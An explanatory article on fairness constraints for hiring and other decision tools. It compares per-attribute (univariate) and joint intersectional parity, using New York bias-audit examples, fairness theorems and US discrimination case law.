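# Joint and one-at-a-time discrimination constraints over several protected attributes

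## Discrimination constraints, and what changes with a second protected attribute

A discrimination constraint sets a numerical limit on how far a model's outcomes, such as hiring or lending decisions, may depend on a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on the basis of which a law or policy forbids discrimination. With one attribute, the constraint caps the gap in outcomes between groups such as men and women. With two attributes, the constraint can be univariate or joint. A univariate constraint caps the gap between men and women and, separately, the gap between racial groups. A joint constraint caps the gaps between all combinations of the attributes, so Black women, Black men, white women and white men each count as a separate group. The choice affects whom the constraint protects and how much data is needed to check it.

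American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself. In disparate impact, the decision relies on other variables that correlate with the attribute, and outcomes still differ between groups. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) point out in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* that deleting the attribute from the data does not address the correlated variables and may conceal their effect. Constraints on outcomes are one response to this problem.

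### One hiring tool, one attribute

Many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of such tools. The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York gives an invented example of a screener that reads résumés and schedules interviews, and selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women.

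The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, here 48.0% for men and 47.0% for women. Statistical parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal across groups. In symbols, with Ŷ for the tool's decision (1 for an interview, 0 for none) and D for the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | D = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | D = woman)

Real applicant pools almost never satisfy this exactly, so a usable constraint includes a tolerance, ε, which is the largest gap it permits. The gap can be a difference, which is one percentage point in the example, or a ratio. New York uses the impact ratio, which Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* defines as a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. In the example, the impact ratio is 1.00 for men and 0.979 for women.

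The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule, which has been in the EEOC (2024) guidelines since 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The rule is still the usual example of how to turn a legal idea into a number, but it may be withdrawn. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and by October a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

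An audit by itself constrains nothing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) lists selection rates and impact ratios as the minimum content of an audit, and the audit rule sets no limit on either. A constraint begins when someone decides that no ratio may fall below 0.8, or that no difference may exceed five points, and then changes the tool until it complies. There are three places to make the change:

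- Pre-processing alters the training data before a model learns from them.
- In-processing builds the limit into the learning algorithm, so that training favours models that respect it.
- Post-processing leaves the model alone and adjusts its decisions afterwards, for example with different cut-off scores.

Statistical parity ignores qualifications. If one group of applicants really has more of the skills that the job needs, it is strange to demand equal selection rates. According to Burrows, the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. The EEOC guidelines similarly treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets the guidelines' other conditions. Under such rules, a gap in selection rates is a reason to ask for a justification, and a good justification can excuse the gap. A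 hard constraint on selection rates removes the gap whether or not a justification exists.

Some criteria take qualifications into account by comparing error rates. Equal opportunity requires that the same share of qualified applicants be selected in every group. Equalized odds also requires this for unqualified applicants. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both criteria. They require a reliable record of who was qualified, which employers seldom have for the applicants they rejected. With several protected attributes, constraints on error rates, like those on selection rates, can be applied to each attribute separately or to all of them jointly.

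### Adding race to gender

The New York example also breaks down applicants by combination of sex and race. The table below includes only non-Hispanic white and non-Hispanic Black applicants, and adds their totals.

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 215 of 412 (52.2%) | 95 of 226 (42.0%) | 310 of 638 (48.6%) |
| Women | 197 of 385 (51.2%) | 75 of 164 (45.7%) | 272 of 549 (49.5%) |
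| Both genders | 412 of 797 (51.7%) | 170 of 390 (43.6%) | 582 of 1,187 (49.0%) |

Each of the four inner cells is a combined group, which consists of the people who have the same value for every protected attribute under consideration, for example Black women. The attribute domain, D, is the set of all such combinations of values, and |D| is the number of combinations. Here |D| is 2 × 2 = 4. The city's full table has two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, so its |D| is 14.

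A marginal rate, shown at the edges, is the selection rate of everyone with one value of one attribute, regardless of their other attributes. It is a weighted average of the inner cells. For example, the women's rate of 49.5% combines 385 white women at 51.2% with 164 Black women at 45.7%.

Write r for a selection rate. A univariate constraint on gender and race looks only at the edges:

|r(men) − r(women)| ≤ ε and |r(white) − r(Black)| ≤ ε

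A joint constraint looks at the inside. For every two combined groups d and d′ it requires:

|r(d) − r(d′)| ≤ ε

Suppose the tolerance is nine percentage points. The marginal gender gap is 1.0 point and the marginal race gap is 8.1, so the tool satisfies both univariate constraints. It fails the joint constraint because Black men trail white men by 10.1 points and white women by 9.1. An employer who looked only at the marginal rates would miss this. White women also do one point worse than white men, while Black women do 3.7 points better than Black men, and the marginal rates combine these opposite gaps into a small advantage for women.

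The full set of 14 groups gives a similar split under the four-fifths rule. Every impact ratio for sex alone or race alone is at least 0.84. Among the combined groups, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below 0.8, with a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so the breach is very weak evidence that anything is wrong with the tool. The gap for Black men deserves more attention because it is based on 226 applicants, even though their ratio of 0.806 just passes.

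At equal tolerance, the joint constraint is at least as strict as the univariate one. Each marginal rate is an average of inner rates, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If all four inner rates are within nine points of each other, the marginal rates must be too. The same reasoning works for ratios, but not when the two constraints have different tolerances. A tool can satisfy a univariate constraint of one point while failing a joint constraint of ten points, or the reverse.

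### How Calmon and colleagues state the choice

The terms "joint" and "univariate" follow Calmon and colleagues, who proposed a pre-processing method that randomly modifies training data, within limits, to reduce discrimination. In Section 2.1 of their April 2017 preprint, they impose discrimination control jointly, which for gender and race means controlling it for "all combinations of gender and race". Univariate discrimination control instead takes the attributes one at a time, "gender without regard to race and vice-versa". They choose joint control because it is more stringent, and they note that legal formulations tend to be univariate.

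The final conference version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, keeps the decision but shortens the wording. The numbered section 2.1 is now a paragraph under a run-in heading, and "discriminatory variables" are called "protected variables" in this passage. The final version omits the phrase about gender without regard to race and the remark that univariate control can take a similar mathematical form. It reduces the observation about the law to a subordinate clause. The fuller explanation is in the preprint, so that is the version to cite when quoting it.

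Strictness alone is a weak reason to choose joint control. A stricter constraint leaves less room for accuracy and needs more data, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how badly off the combined groups would be without it. Calmon and colleagues do not argue that point in either version of their paper. Their main experiments in the conference version do not address it either, because each uses a single two-valued attribute, for which joint and univariate control are the same.

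They cite no statute or case for their remark about the law. The remark fits the four-fifths rule, which refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and calls for records by sex and by race. New York's audit rule is an exception, at least for measurement, because auditors there must report rates for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations.

Intersectional fairness is the broader term for criteria that protect combinations of attributes, used for example in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces the idea to Crenshaw's 1989 legal scholarship and contrasts it with the standard analysis, which forms groups from a single attribute and tests for parity across them.

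*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which looks for individual cases of discrimination, separates "multiple" from "intersectional" discrimination. It counts a case as multiple when the gap in outcomes exceeds a threshold for gender and also, separately, for race. It counts a case as intersectional when the gap exceeds the threshold for the combination, with white men as the comparison group. Multiple discrimination, like the univariate approach, considers each attribute separately, but it requires both gaps to be excessive, whereas a single excessive gap violates a univariate constraint.

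### The decisions in order

Anyone imposing or judging a constraint on a tool like the New York screener first needs to know how well limits on the marginal rates, taken one attribute at a time, protect groups defined by both attributes. In the example, the rate for Black men is about ten points below the rate for white men, while the marginal rates for each attribute differ by no more than nine points. Whether joint constraints are worth considering depends on how much larger the gaps between combined groups can get, even when the marginal rates are exactly equal.

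A court or regulator may compare women with men, or Black women with white men, and a tool can pass one comparison and fail the other. The law rarely specifies every group to compare, so someone has to decide which attributes to combine, how finely to divide them, and whether a group of 17 people should have its own constraint.

Once the groups are chosen, a constraint can compare every group with every other (a pairwise constraint) or each group with a fixed reference rate (a target constraint). The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of groups in the pairwise case, and in proportion to it in the target case. Each comparison needs enough people in the groups involved to tell a real gap from chance. If the data fall short, the practitioner has to merge groups or loosen the tolerance.

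Training comes after this, as do the questions of how much the constraints reduce accuracy and whether they still hold for new applicants. Measurements from systems that handled attributes one at a time can then indicate how large the gaps between combined groups are in practice, and so how much a joint constraint would have to correct.

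## Why equal rates for each attribute do not give equal rates for their combinations

A joint constraint also limits the gaps between marginal rates, because each marginal rate is a weighted average of combined-group rates. But all the marginal rates can be equal even when a tool rejects every member of one combined group.

### From combined groups to single attributes

Let w be the share of women who are white. Then:

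r(women) = w · r(white women) + (1 − w) · r(Black women)

The two weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the women's rate lies between the rates for the two subgroups of women. The other marginal rates are bounded in the same way. If m is the lowest of the four combined rates and M is the highest, then no two marginal rates differ by more than M − m, and the ratio between any two is at least m/M. A joint constraint that keeps M − m within ε, or m/M at 0.8 or more, therefore guarantees the same bound for each attribute separately.

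Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) prove this in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* for any number of attributes and any subset of them. For example, a limit that holds across all combinations of gender, race and nationality also holds for gender alone and for gender combined with nationality. Their criterion, differential fairness, limits the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates for every outcome, so it compares rejection rates as well as selection rates.

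Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, extend the result to other measures of unfairness that compare each group with the whole population. The measure only needs to be quasiconvex, meaning that its value for a mixture of groups never exceeds the highest value among those groups. The averaging argument also applies to gaps in error rates. For equal opportunity, the weights are shares of the qualified women instead of all women, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) derives the case of exact parity from the law of total probability, the textbook name for the averaging formula.

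The theorem limits the size of a marginal gap but not its direction. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions, adapted from a medical dataset:

| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Gender A does better within each race and worse overall. About three quarters of its applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates, while most applicants of gender B belong to race 1. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The theorem still holds. The largest log ratio is 1.511 between combined groups, 0.867 between races and 0.233 between genders. (The 1.511 comes from rejections: the university turns down 31.3% of gender B applicants of race 2 and only 6.9% of gender A applicants of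 race 1.)

Gender A has a lower admission rate overall but a higher one within each race. If the university met a univariate constraint on gender by admitting more gender A applicants of both races, it would close the overall gap but widen the gender gap within each race.

The proof also depends on how a joint constraint treats small groups. Some criteria multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that a handful of people cannot dominate the result. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, show that a small joint gap then no longer guarantees a small gap for each attribute. Their example has 256 people with eight two-valued attributes, one person for each combination. An algorithm splits them into two clusters that are completely segregated by the first attribute, so the weighted gap for that attribute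 is 1/2. But each combined group has a weight of 1/256, so the weighted joint gap is only 1/256. Without the weights, both gaps would be 1.

Leaving small groups out of the constraint causes a similar problem, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*. Suppose that a tool selects 50% of every group of men. Of 100 women, 50 belong to one large combined group with a rate of 50%, and the other 50 belong to ten groups of five, each with a rate of 20%. A constraint that skips groups of fewer than ten people is satisfied, although the women's overall rate is only 35%. Kim and colleagues therefore constrain the single attributes alongside the larger combined groups. Anyone who weights or drops small groups should do the same, because the constraint on combined groups then no longer guarantees equal rates for each single attribute.

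### Two ways for the combined groups to diverge

The next table gives two invented sets of selection rates. The four combined groups are equal in size, so each marginal rate is a simple average of two combined rates.

| | Crossed pattern | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 60% |
| Black men | 60% | 51% |
| White women | 60% | 51% |
| Black women | 40% | 43.35% |
| All men | 50% | 55.5% |
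| All women | 50% | 47.2% |
| All white applicants | 50% | 55.5% |
| All Black applicants | 50% | 47.2% |
| Lowest impact ratio, one attribute at a time | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Lowest impact ratio, combined groups | 0.67 | 0.72 |

In the crossed pattern, every marginal rate is 50%, so the tool satisfies a univariate constraint even at a tolerance of zero. Yet white men and Black women are selected at two thirds the rate of white women and Black men, which is below the four-fifths threshold. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) attributes such cases to group averages, in which good scores for some members of a group offset poor scores for others. Michael Kearns and colleagues named the problem fairness gerrymandering.

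Rates can be equal for each attribute and still differ as much as possible between combined groups. In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) give an example in which all Black men and all white women pass, but no Black women or white men do. The impact ratio is 1 for each attribute and 0 for the combined groups. The same problem arises with error rates. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes that equal true positive rates for each attribute put no limit on the gap between combined groups, so it treats its own results for several attributes as evidence of marginal fairness only.

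In accumulation, by contrast, the reductions for each attribute multiply. If being a woman and being Black each multiply an applicant's chance by 0.85, each attribute alone passes the four-fifths rule. But Black women's rate is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of white men's, which fails it. A third attribute of the same strength would lower the ratio to 0.61, and a fourth to 0.52.

A stricter univariate limit reduces the disparity that can accumulate across attributes. If effects multiply in this way, a minimum ratio of about 0.894 for each of two attributes guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 for the combined groups. With three attributes, the minimum is about 0.928. Even requiring equal rates for each attribute does not rule out the crossed pattern.

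A tolerance can also hide a disadvantage to a single combined group. Black women are 42% of the Black applicants in the four-group New York table. If every other group had the same selection rate, the rate for Black women could be almost 12 points lower before the race gap reached five points. The gender gap would then be only about 3.6 points, because Black women are a smaller share of the women than of the Black applicants.

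With two two-valued attributes, exact univariate parity means that a shortfall in one subgroup must be offset by a surplus in others. Suppose that Black women receive 18 fewer interviews than they would at the overall rate. White women must receive 18 more to keep the women's total unchanged, and Black men must receive 18 more to keep the total for Black applicants unchanged. White men must then receive 18 fewer.

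The same 18 interviews are a larger share of a smaller group, so the smallest group's rate moves the most. Take 1,000 applicants and an overall selection rate of 90%:

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 324 of 380 (85.3%) | 288 of 300 (96.0%) | 612 of 680 (90.0%) |
| Women | 288 of 300 (96.0%) | 0 of 20 (0.0%) | 288 of 320 (90.0%) |
| Both genders | 612 of 680 (90.0%) | 288 of 320 (90.0%) | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) |

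All four marginal rates are exactly 90%, yet the tool rejects every Black woman. If the four groups were equal in size, each marginal rate would be the average of two groups' rates. Since no rate can exceed 100%, no group's rate could then be below 80%. This minimum falls as the overall rate falls, and once the overall rate is 50% or less, even equal-sized groups can have a joint impact ratio of zero.

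Training for accuracy under univariate constraints can produce equal rates for each attribute but unequal rates for their combinations, even if nobody intends it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, three independent attributes each raise or lower the true rate of favourable labels by a fifth, from a base of 50%. The true rate is 40% or 60% for each attribute taken alone, but 86.4% for people with all three favourable values and 25.6% for people with none.

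They then work out an optimal classifier under exact univariate parity. Every marginal selection rate is 50%, but the rates for the combined groups range from 38.4% to 65.6%. The group with the lowest true rate has the highest selection rate, while people with every favourable value are selected at 46.4% despite having the highest true rate. The classifier selects the six groups with mixed values at their true rates and adjusts only the rates of the two extreme groups to achieve parity.

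Its error, meaning the average distance between a group's selection rate and that group's true rate, is 0.100, against 0.148 for the best classifier under joint parity. The example shows that optimising for accuracy can favour leaving the combined groups unequal, because this reduces accuracy less than equalising them would. The example is artificial, so it does not show how often trained models behave this way.

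### How much univariate parity leaves open

The number of gaps that univariate parity leaves unconstrained follows from counting equalities. With K₁ values of one attribute and K₂ of another, there are K₁K₂ combined rates. Joint parity makes them all equal, which takes K₁K₂ − 1 independent equalities. Univariate parity takes K₁ − 1 for the first attribute and K₂ − 1 for the second, or K₁ + K₂ − 2 in total. The difference is:

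(K₁K₂ − 1) − (K₁ + K₂ − 2) = (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1)

This assumes that every combined group has at least one member. For New York's two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, joint parity imposes 13 equalities and univariate parity imposes 7, so univariate parity leaves 6 degrees of freedom. Univariate parity gives each racial category the same overall rate, but men's and women's rates can still differ within each of the seven categories. The only other requirement is that these seven gaps, suitably weighted, cancel out across the whole pool, so six can vary freely and together determine the seventh.

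With two two-valued attributes, the three numbers are 3, 2 and 1. The free quantity is the difference between the gender gap among white applicants and the gender gap among Black applicants, which statisticians call an interaction:

[r(white men) − r(white women)] − [r(Black men) − r(Black women)]

When the four groups are equal in size, the white men's rate minus the Black women's rate equals the gender gap (men minus women) plus the race gap (white minus Black). The white women's rate minus the Black men's rate equals the race gap minus the gender gap. If both gaps are zero, white men therefore have the same rate as Black women, and white women have the same rate as Black men, but the rates of these two pairs can still differ by any amount.

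The interaction distinguishes the two patterns in the earlier table. In the crossed pattern, it is −40 points, and both marginal gaps are zero. Under accumulation, it is only 1.35 points, and the 16.65-point gap between white men and Black women is the sum of two marginal gaps of 8.325 points each, both of which the four-fifths rule permits. An auditor who finds a large joint gap can calculate the interaction to see whether a tighter univariate limit would have prevented the gap.

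Univariate parity leaves more differences between combined groups unconstrained as the number of attributes grows. Three two-valued attributes have eight combined groups, so joint parity imposes seven equalities. Univariate parity imposes only three, which leaves four independent differences unconstrained. Constraining every pair of attributes as well would remove three of these, but the remaining difference can still be large. In the three-attribute example from Yang and colleagues, the rates for groups defined by any two attributes are all either 48% or 52%. A constraint on pairs with a tolerance of five points would therefore be satisfied, even though the rates for groups defined by all three attributes differ by up to 27 points.

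### When marginal rates do limit the joint gap

Marginal rates can bound the joint gap if the interactions between attributes are restricted. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) look for such a restriction in the statistical relations between the attributes. They measure unfairness as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, so equal rates give 0 and an impact ratio of 0.85 gives 0.163. Joint unfairness, u\*, is the largest such value over all pairs of combined groups and all outcomes. Marginal unfairness, uₖ\*, is the largest value for attribute k alone.

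Their Proposition 3.1 makes two assumptions. The attributes must be independent of one another in the whole population, so that, for example, the share of women is the same in every racial group. They must also be independent among people who receive the same decision, so that the share of women is the same in every racial group of selected applicants, and likewise among the rejected. Under both assumptions, joint unfairness is at most the sum of the marginal values:

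u\* ≤ u₁\* + u₂\* + … + u_d\*

The proof uses Bayes' rule to turn the rate of a combined group into a product. For gender g and race h, and any decision y:

P(Ŷ = y | g, h) = P(Ŷ = y) · [P(Ŷ = y | g) / P(Ŷ = y)] · [P(Ŷ = y | h) / P(Ŷ = y)]

Each attribute multiplies the rate by its own factor, which does not depend on the other attributes. The group with the highest factor for every attribute therefore has the highest combined rate, and the group with the lowest factor for every attribute has the lowest. The ratio between these two rates is the product of the marginal ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

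Even when the attributes are independent in the population, equal rates for each attribute do not guarantee equal rates for their combinations. Molina and Loiseau give a counterexample with two independent attributes in which the combined groups have selection rates of 25% and 75% in a crossed pattern. Every marginal gap is zero, yet joint unfairness is log 3 because one rate is three times the other. The attributes are independent among all applicants but not among those selected.

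The full proposition does not apply to the accumulation pattern, because gender and race are not independent among the rejected. The pattern's joint ratio of 0.7225 still equals the product of its two marginal ratios of 0.85, as in the proposition, because a variant in the paper's appendix does apply. The variant considers a single outcome, here selection, and requires independence only in the whole pool and among the selected. The accumulation pattern has both.

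In fact, the full proposition can never describe accumulation when the decision is yes or no. Let G be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let R be 1 for white applicants and 0 for Black applicants. The law of total covariance splits the association between them into a part within each decision and a part between decisions:

Cov(G, R) = E[Cov(G, R | Ŷ)] + Cov(E[G | Ŷ], E[R | Ŷ])

Independence in the population makes the left side zero. Independence given the decision makes the first term on the right zero. The last term must therefore be zero too. With two possible decisions and an overall selection rate p, it equals:

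p(1 − p) · (share of men among the selected − share of men among the rejected) · (share of white applicants among the selected − share of white applicants among the rejected)

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so unless the tool selects everyone or no one, either gender or race must be unrelated to the decision. The same argument applies to every pair of attributes, and to attributes with more than two values, taken one value at a time. So at most one attribute can be related to the decision, and all the others must have equal marginal rates. The sum in the proposition then has at most one nonzero term. With three or more possible outcomes, positive and negative terms can cancel, so several attributes can be related to the decision at once.

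In the accumulation pattern, men make up 54.1% of the selected and 45.7% of the rejected, and so do white applicants. Neither difference is zero, so the two assumptions cannot both be true. Molina and Loiseau consider the assumptions too strong to expect in practice, but do not single out binary decisions. For a hiring screener, the proposition is more useful as an explanation of how marginal gaps combine than as a guarantee.

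Their Theorem 3.2 drops the assumptions and adds a penalty for dependence instead. For each combined group, it takes the logarithm of the group's actual share of the population divided by the share that independence would predict. The standard deviation of this quantity is σ. A second standard deviation, σ_y, does the same with shares among people who received the same decision. The theorem combines them into one number:

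s\* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2)

This is zero exactly when both assumptions of Proposition 3.1 hold. The guarantee concerns most comparisons, not all of them. Draw a decision at random, then draw two people independently from those who received it, and compare their combined groups' rates for that decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log ratio is no larger than:

2√2 · s\* / √δ + the largest sum of marginal log ratios for any one decision

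The proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and is often far from tight as a result. At δ = 0.1, the theorem multiplies s\* by almost 9. The two patterns from the earlier table show the effect:

| | Crossed pattern | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence, s\* | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Penalty at δ = 0.1 | 1.78 | 0.09 |
| Largest sum of marginal log ratios | 0 | 0.34 |
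| Ratio that the theorem guarantees for 90% of comparisons | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Actual lowest ratio, counting selections and rejections | 0.67 | 0.71 |

For the accumulation pattern, the guaranteed ratio is fairly close to the true one. For the crossed pattern, where marginal rates are most misleading, the theorem's bound does reflect the dependence, but the guaranteed ratio of 0.17 is too low to reassure a regulator. Up to a tenth of comparisons can also be worse than the bound. A small group can fall entirely within that tenth, and lowering δ to protect it increases the penalty. Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective" and value them mainly for explaining how marginal and joint fairness are related.

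Applying the theorem also requires more than the marginal rates. Calculating s\* exactly requires the share of every combined group in the population and among people who received each decision, and those shares are enough to calculate the combined selection rates directly. Using s\* may still help because it can be easier to estimate than the rate of a very small group. An employer who knows only the marginal rates cannot tell whether there is a crossed pattern in the combined rates.

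## What the law asks to be compared

Whether an employer has to look for a crossed pattern depends on which groups the law requires it to compare. American enforcement agencies have compared one attribute at a time since 1978. The courts have been more willing to consider combinations, although the court in the best-known early decision refused to.

### Five Black women at General Motors

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), five Black women relied on it to challenge layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. Under the union contract, the last workers hired were the first laid off. The women argued that this rule continued the effects of earlier discrimination, because General Motors had hired almost no Black women in the years when other workers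 were gaining seniority.

*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the appeal decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, reports how many Black women the plant employed. Before 1970 it employed one, a janitor. It hired six Black women for production in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, a recession cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, compared with every Black woman except the janitor.

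The trial court considered sex and race separately. General Motors had employed women since before 1964, so the court saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority rule to perpetuate. But none of the women who worked in production before 1970 was Black. They made seats and upholstery in the plant's cushion room. In effect, the court treated the hiring of other women as evidence that the company had not discriminated against Black women. It accepted that the plaintiffs had stated a race claim, but suggested that they join a race discrimination suit already pending against the company, although their lawyers had objected that the case was not purely about race.

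The district court gave two main reasons for refusing to combine the claims. It found no sign that Congress had meant to give Black women "greater standing" than, say, Black men. It also feared that combining claims would create endless new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The first reason does not apply to a joint constraint, which gives every combined group the same protection, including Black men. The number of groups is a real difficulty for anyone who has to monitor them all at once, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a claim by one group that can point to its own near-total exclusion.

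The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, but it offered no alternative. It resolved the main dispute on other grounds, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that genuine seniority systems are lawful even if they perpetuate discrimination from before the Act.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous in her 1989 article *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She argued that courts took white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and Black men's as the model of race discrimination, so Black women could win only if their experience matched one of the two. She compared discrimination against Black women to an accident at a crossroads, where the harm may come from either direction or both at once.

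Crenshaw also discussed *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), which had the opposite problem. The court doubted that a woman who complained of discrimination as a Black woman could represent all women. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, and there were too few Black women for those statistics to prove her claim. A right to the joint comparison is therefore of little use when the group is too small to give reliable statistics.

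Later courts moved away from *DeGraffenreid*. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it does not discriminate against Black men or white women. In *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), a law school had rejected a woman of Vietnamese descent for a program director post. The trial court pointed to the school's favourable treatment of an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit reversed, because Asian women can face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women face.

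In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal court in Washington allowed claims to combine two characteristics but no more, for much the same reason that had worried the judge in St. Louis. *Jefferies* and *Lam* each concerned a decision about one person. They establish that a Black woman can sue as a Black woman, but they do not require employers to calculate selection rates for every combined group.

### The four-fifths rule and Question 17

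The main federal text on selection rates is the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, together with the agencies' official questions and answers, EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. In the agencies' example of the four-fifths rule, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the white rate gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian ratio indicates adverse impact, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

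The agencies call this a rule of thumb and give examples in which it misleads. Suppose an arrest-record check disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold, although Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from large national samples.

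In another example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio of the Black hiring rate to the white hiring rate is 0.75, but if one of the white hires had been Black, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agencies would not act on that evidence alone. They also do not expect impact calculations for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant labour force or applicant pool.

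In their answer to Question 17, the agencies say to compare the sexes and, separately, the races, rather than subgroups such as white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They reason that neutral and objective procedures free of adverse impact on any race or sex "are unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup". Employers do not have to compare subgroups, but they must keep records, and the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

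The agencies cite no evidence for "unlikely", and their premise is weaker than it sounds because they count a procedure as free of adverse impact at a ratio of 0.80, well short of equal rates. Under accumulation, a procedure with ratios of 0.80 for women and for Black applicants passes both tests but can select Black women at only 0.64 times the rate for white men.

A disadvantage that falls on Black women alone is even harder to detect. Suppose that the other three groups all have the same selection rate, and let ρ be Black women's rate divided by that rate. Let s be Black women's share of all women or of all Black applicants, whichever is larger. The lower of the two single-attribute ratios is then:

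1 − s(1 − ρ)

This is at least 0.80 whenever ρ is at least 1 − 0.2/s. The smaller the share, the worse the treatment that passes:

| Black women's share (s) | Lowest ratio for Black women that passes both comparisons |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 42%, as in the four-group New York table | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.33 |
| 20% or less | 0 |

At a share of 20% or less, an employer could reject every Black woman and still pass. The agencies' remark about apparent exclusion would cover that extreme case, but it is much less useful in the first row, where Black women are selected at 60% of everyone else's rate.

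Calling a rule "neutral and objective" does not make the premise true. General Motors' layoff rule used only hiring dates, yet it removed every Black woman from production. The opinions do not report layoff rates for all women or for all Black workers, so the case is not a clean counterexample. But it shows how a neutral rule can affect one combined group especially badly when earlier decisions treated that group differently. A hiring tool trained on past decisions could have the same effect.

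### New York's three tables

New York City requires the intersectional comparison that Question 17 makes optional. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, which implements Local Law 144 of 2021, requires bias audits to give separate impact ratios for the sexes, for racial and ethnic categories, and for "intersectional categories of sex, ethnicity, and race". The department describes its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines. The arithmetic is consistent, but the intersectional ratios go beyond what the federal agencies require.

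In the rule's first example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women. An auditor may not have to report it at all, because the rule lets auditors leave out impact ratios for any category with less than 2% of the data. The intersectional table covers 2,571 people, so the cut-off is about 51. Three groups fall below it:

| Combined group | Selected | Share of data | Impact ratio |
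|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 15 of 32 | 1.2% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 11 of 24 | 0.9% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 0.7% | 0.789 |

If the auditor excludes this group, the lowest remaining ratio is 0.806, for Black men, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule for every remaining group. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the excluded group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate its ratio themselves (41.2% / 52.2% = 0.789).

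The federal agencies apply their 2% threshold to whole racial groups, whereas New York applies the same percentage to groups already divided by sex. A racial group split evenly between men and women must therefore make up at least 4% of the data to be guaranteed inclusion in the third table.

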